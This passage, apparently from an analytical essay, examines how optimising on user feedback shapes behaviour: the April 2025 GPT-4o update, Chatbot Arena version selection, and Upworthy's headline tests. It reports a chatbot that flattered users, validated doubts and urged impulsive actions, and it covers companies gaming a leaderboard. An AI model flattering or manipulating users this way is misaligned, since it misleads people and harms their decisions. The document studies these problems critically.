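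Some trends in a chatbot's style may not come from users' preferences. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, the average number in the chatbot's replies still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Similarly, rhythms became more varied in the coin-toss run in µTunes, which used no votes.

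### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which users' judgements themselves, and not just the way they were recorded, seem to have been at fault. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

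The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. But the update also changed the use of memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

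The decision to release the model is clearer evidence about live judgement. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which it uses to compare people's ratings, their choices between replies and how they use each version. The results suggested that people liked the update. OpenAI was choosing between two models using live responses, without needing a reward model to predict them, and those responses favoured the sycophantic model. The laboratory studies of sycophancy had given reason to expect this.

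Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI's other tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of the full release, from early usage and internal signals that included user feedback. Real users therefore helped expose it, as Cursor's argument would predict. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so finding the problem this way meant exposing many people to it. The earlier test had also involved real users, but after the release many more people could try the model in more situations and describe what was wrong, which a thumbs-up or an average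 rating can't convey.

On the Sunday night, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the sycophancy. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and said that behavioural problems could block a release even if A/B tests looked good. Such a rule prevents a model's popularity from overriding a separate measure of its behaviour.

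In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That could help when users are later disappointed by a reply they first liked, but it won't help when they stay happy with bad advice because they never learn it was bad.

### Choosing models by public vote

A company can exploit users' votes without training on them, by testing many versions and publishing only the most popular. On Chatbot Arena, voters don't know which models they are comparing, and a Bradley–Terry model converts their votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

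To show that testing several versions of a model could raise a company's published score, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena's leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

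The two sides disagreed more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but they give it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how widely the simulated versions vary, a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

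A rough calculation supports an effect of that size for identical models. On a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the noise in a score after n votes in evenly matched contests has a standard deviation of about

347 / √n.

With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the highest of 50 equally good versions would score about 2.25 × 6.3, or 14 points, too high. As Arena says, new votes would remove this advantage, because a model's luck in the first round does not affect later votes.

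However, new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from the voters' shared tastes. Suppose a company tests 27 versions whose true appeal to voters varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. After 3,000 votes each, the winner scores on average about 33 points above the typical version, of which 5 points are noise and 28 are real appeal. If half of the variation in appeal comes from a chatty style that doesn't make answers better, 14 of those 28 points come from style, and more votes won't remove them. Arena argues that any substantial boost must come from improvements to the model and that helping companies find their best version is good. This is right only if the answers voters prefer are also better answers.

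Meta's Llama 4 Maverick illustrates the concern. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the model reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, but users didn't think it was that good. The leaderboard version may have been slightly different, "optimized for conversationality". Users noticed the difference once they could try the public version, but their disappointment doesn't show that the leaderboard version gave worse answers.

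Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, still lets companies test several private versions of a model, but treats a score based on votes from before the model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that gives Arena early access for a public launch must confirm in writing that it intends to release the same model. These rules address lucky scores and switched models, but not voters' preferences for style.

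Adjusting the scores for style can help with those preferences. An analyst can add the difference in length, for example, to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that A beats B = difference in adjusted scores + γ × difference in length.

Suppose A wins 55% of its comparisons with B, which corresponds to log odds of 0.20. If A's longer answers account for 0.25 of this, the remainder is −0.05, and A's expected win rate with answers of equal length is about 49%. Adjusting for length could therefore reverse their ranking.

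This correction depends on which features the analyst includes. If it covers only length and formatting, a company can still select versions for warmth or confidence. The correction can also remove too much, since a longer answer may be better because it contains more information. An analyst can't tell from the votes alone whether people value length for itself or for the information it adds. Afrin and Shihab identified the same problem with any panel's shared bias.

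Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena's data could produce gains that don't carry over to other tasks. They trained three versions of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples taken from the site. On 500 Arena-style questions, GPT-4o preferred their answers to a standard model's 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On a test of general knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. As Arena objected, GPT-4o's judgments don't measure how much the model would gain in real votes. The model may also have improved at the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, which would help those visitors but make the leaderboard a poorer guide for anyone with different needs.

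### Headlines chosen by clicks

News websites used live selection on a large scale before chatbots did. Upworthy, founded in 2012, showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines, and the most promising went into a test. Readers' clicks determined the winner, without a reward model.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of Upworthy's headline tests, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. The average click rate was 1.39%. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one negative word would raise a 1.39% click rate to about 1.42%. A later analysis of Upworthy's tests, *Negativity and Identity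 Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, found a 9.9% increase for headlines that combined negativity with language about group identity.

A single test could hardly detect an effect of 2.3%, because the average headline received only about 52 clicks, which gave its click rate a random error of about 14%. Of two otherwise equally appealing headlines, the one with an extra negative word would win only about 55% of the time. But this small advantage could add up if editors kept copying the style of the winners. Under the same simple model as for agreeable replies, the share of headlines in the more negative style would rise from 50% to about 87% after twenty rounds.

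A click records that someone wanted to see the story, but not what they thought after reading it, so a misleading headline can earn the same reward as an accurate one. If the aim is to give people stories they value, this is a recording error, because the system counts the click before the reader has judged the story. A site could reduce this error by asking readers afterwards whether the story was worth their time. The tests measured the target directly if the aim is only to attract clicks.

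The study doesn't show that negative headlines misled anyone or led to worse stories. Upworthy randomized whole headlines instead of adding a negative word to otherwise identical ones, so other differences in wording may explain part of the effect. Upworthy also objected in its reply that a headline with negative words isn't necessarily negative, giving the example "5 times Jimmy Carter proved the haters wrong".

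Upworthy says it now relies on its editors' judgement instead of testing which headlines get the most clicks. It says the style it had made famous lost its novelty and fell out of favour around 2014. Robertson and colleagues found that later headlines in the archive received fewer clicks than earlier ones, which is consistent with this account.
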